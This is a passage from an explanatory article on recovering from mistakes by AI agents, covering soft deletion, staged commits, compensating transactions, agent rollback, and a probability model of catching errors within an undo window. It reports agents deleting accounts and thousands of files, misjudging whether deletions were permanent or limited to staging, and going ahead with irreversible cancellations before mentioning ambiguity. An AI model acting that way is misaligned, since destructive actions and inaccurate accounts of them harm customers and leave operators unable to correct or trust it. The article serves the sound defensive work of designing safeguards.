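Soft deletion covers only the kinds of deletion that someone has built it for. Railway had it on its website but not in the part of the API that the agent used. Railway's 48-hour hold on volumes still does not cover data deleted inside a database whose volume stays in place. In the forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had lost part of a database this way asked the company to search its disaster backups. Soft deletion also does nothing about side effects, so Dana's customers would still have received their emails.

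A staged commit collects proposed changes and applies them only after a person or another program approves them. Railway's website handles changes to a customer's project this way. People may approve changes without reading them, as they do with other approval prompts. The data may also change while a proposal waits. For example, a test account listed for deletion could become a paying customer's before it is deleted. One system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore checks each proposal again when committing it and rejects any that are out of date.

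The same system sends external effects through an outbox, a queue that releases messages after the commitment and avoids sending them twice. Dana's company could also hold closure emails in such a queue for a day. Customers would wait longer for a routine confirmation, but Dana could cancel the emails if she found the mistake before the queue released them.

Such delays matter because agents act quickly. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

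### Compensating actions and dry runs

A compensating transaction offsets an action that has already completed, as a refund offsets a payment. Garcia-Molina and Salem described the idea for databases in 1987 under the name "saga". They divided a long job into steps, each with its own compensating step. If step four fails, the system runs the compensations for steps three, two and one, in that order.

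A compensation may not fully restore the earlier state. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, removing a newly created table left an empty internal table in the database. That leftover table is harmless, but other lasting effects may matter more to the people affected. Dana can re-create an account and apologise to the customer, but the customer may still have missed a delivery. Compensations can also fail, for instance if a bank rejects a refund, so a system needs a plan for that.

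A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. It could have listed the 412 accounts for Dana before the deletion. She would have needed the list to include recent payments. A preview that covered only the database would have left out the emails.

The preview itself may also have side effects. In many databases, a command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't accept a command's first word as proof that the command is harmless.

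### Rolling back an agent

Restoring the database doesn't change the agent's conversation history. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent holds from the changes it has made to the outside world. Software can always roll back the information by truncating the conversation history, but it can reverse only some of the changes.

Problems arise when the agent's conversation and the database no longer match. If Dana rewound the conversation to before the deletion but left the database alone, the agent would proceed as if the accounts still existed. If she restored only the database, the conversation would still contain a message that the agent had removed them. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that such claims can be out of date after a restoration.

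*AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a memory of what went wrong for the agent to use when it tries again. Without that memory, Dana's agent could read the same notes file, delete the same accounts and trigger another 412 emails. *ACRFence* (2026) records irreversible effects so that a restored agent does not unknowingly repeat them. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out, this works only if somebody has identified those effects as irreversible.

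Other systems prepare recovery in advance. SagaLLM writes compensating actions when it plans a job. *POLAR* (2026) works out a recovery sequence before an action runs and shows it to whoever must approve the action. In Dana's case, the sequence might have been "restore 412 accounts from the 02:00 copy", with no step for the emails. The missing step would have been a useful warning if the system had known about the emails.

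Research on recovery lags behind research on detection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that systems are increasingly able to detect when something has gone wrong but much less often able to undo the consequences.

### The chance of discovery in time

Soft deletion and backups expire, so recovery depends on how soon somebody notices. Let *T* be the time from the action to its discovery and *W* the undo window, the period during which the action can still be reversed. If discovery within the window is enough, then

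P(recovery) = P(*T* ≤ *W*).

A simple model assumes that an undiscovered mistake is equally likely to come to light in any hour. *T* then follows an exponential distribution, and if the mean discovery time is *m*,

P(recovery) = 1 − e^(−*W*/*m*).

With a 48-hour window, a mean of 24 hours gives 1 − e^(−48/24) = 0.86, and a mean of seven days (168 hours) gives 1 − e^(−48/168) = 0.25.

| Undo window | Mean discovery time of 24 hours | Mean discovery time of 7 days |
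|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 86% | 25% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 63% |
| 30 days | Almost 100% | 99% |

A company can improve its chances of recovering data that an agent deleted by mistake if it keeps deleted data longer or finds the mistake sooner. Longer storage costs more and keeps personal data that customers may have asked the company to erase. Finding mistakes sooner also limits the harm they do before the company corrects them.

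The operator also needs time to respond. If she takes six hours to reach someone who can stop the final deletion, the effective window is 42 hours, and the chance with a 24-hour mean falls to 83%.

The exponential model can be badly wrong even if the mean is right. Suppose people discover 90% of mistakes after an average of one day and the other 10% after an average of 61 days. The overall mean is again seven days, but the chance of discovery within 48 hours is 78% rather than 25%. A company should record how long each discovery took and count the share that fell within the window. Even that share will be too high, because mistakes that nobody has found are missing from the records.

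Large mistakes also tend to surface sooner. Suppose customers whose accounts are wrongly deleted notice and complain after 60 days on average, independently of one another. The chance of at least one complaint within 48 hours would be 3% if the agent had deleted one account, but it is 71% with 37. The closure emails, the only effect Dana cannot undo, probably made discovery faster still and so may have helped her reverse the other effects.

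### Who should classify an action as irreversible

An agent that asks for permission only before irreversible actions must judge which actions are irreversible, and it often lacks the facts to do so. Dana's agent may not have known when the company took its last backup or that a deletion triggered an email. The Replit agent wrongly called a deletion permanent, and the PocketOS agent, if its own account is right, thought that a deletion would affect only staging.

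Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in plain text boxes was restored in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but lost in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. An agent that knew only the command "close tab" could not have predicted whether the text would be recoverable.

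An agent's wrong belief that it can undo an action may also make it less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one item, while limiting how much of the search results they saw. Some agents went ahead more often when the action was reversible, and in one condition the increase was 21 to 44 percentage points for four of them. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B also tended to mention the other match too late. In one condition, it did so only after the cancellation had gone through in 63% of the runs in which it acted.

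The company that runs a service knows what each command does, and the operator's company knows about its own backups, emails and other connected systems. Both should therefore help classify the agent's actions before it starts. Waghmare and Sufi treat any unknown action as irreversible and require a company to document its reason for moving an action to a lower class. An agent could still be allowed to raise the class, since asking a needless question usually does less harm than losing a database.

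People don't classify actions consistently either. Waghmare and Sufi compiled draft classes for 536 tools. When Sufi rated 148 of them again with help from an AI, only 75 ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were higher. Sufi co-wrote the paper and saw the AI's suggestions for most tools, so this does not measure how often independent experts would agree.

Caution also interrupts work when there is no attack. The researchers applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack and found that the software would have prompted for approval 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a prompt. That could bring back approval fatigue unless companies make more actions truly reversible.

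A company should test its claims that actions can be undone, because a documented undo command may not restore everything. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, undoing a Git commit normally worked, but if the commit completed a merge, Git lost its record that a merge had been in progress. Dana's company could delete a few invented accounts in an isolated copy of its systems, restore them, and check whether the copy had tried to send any emails.
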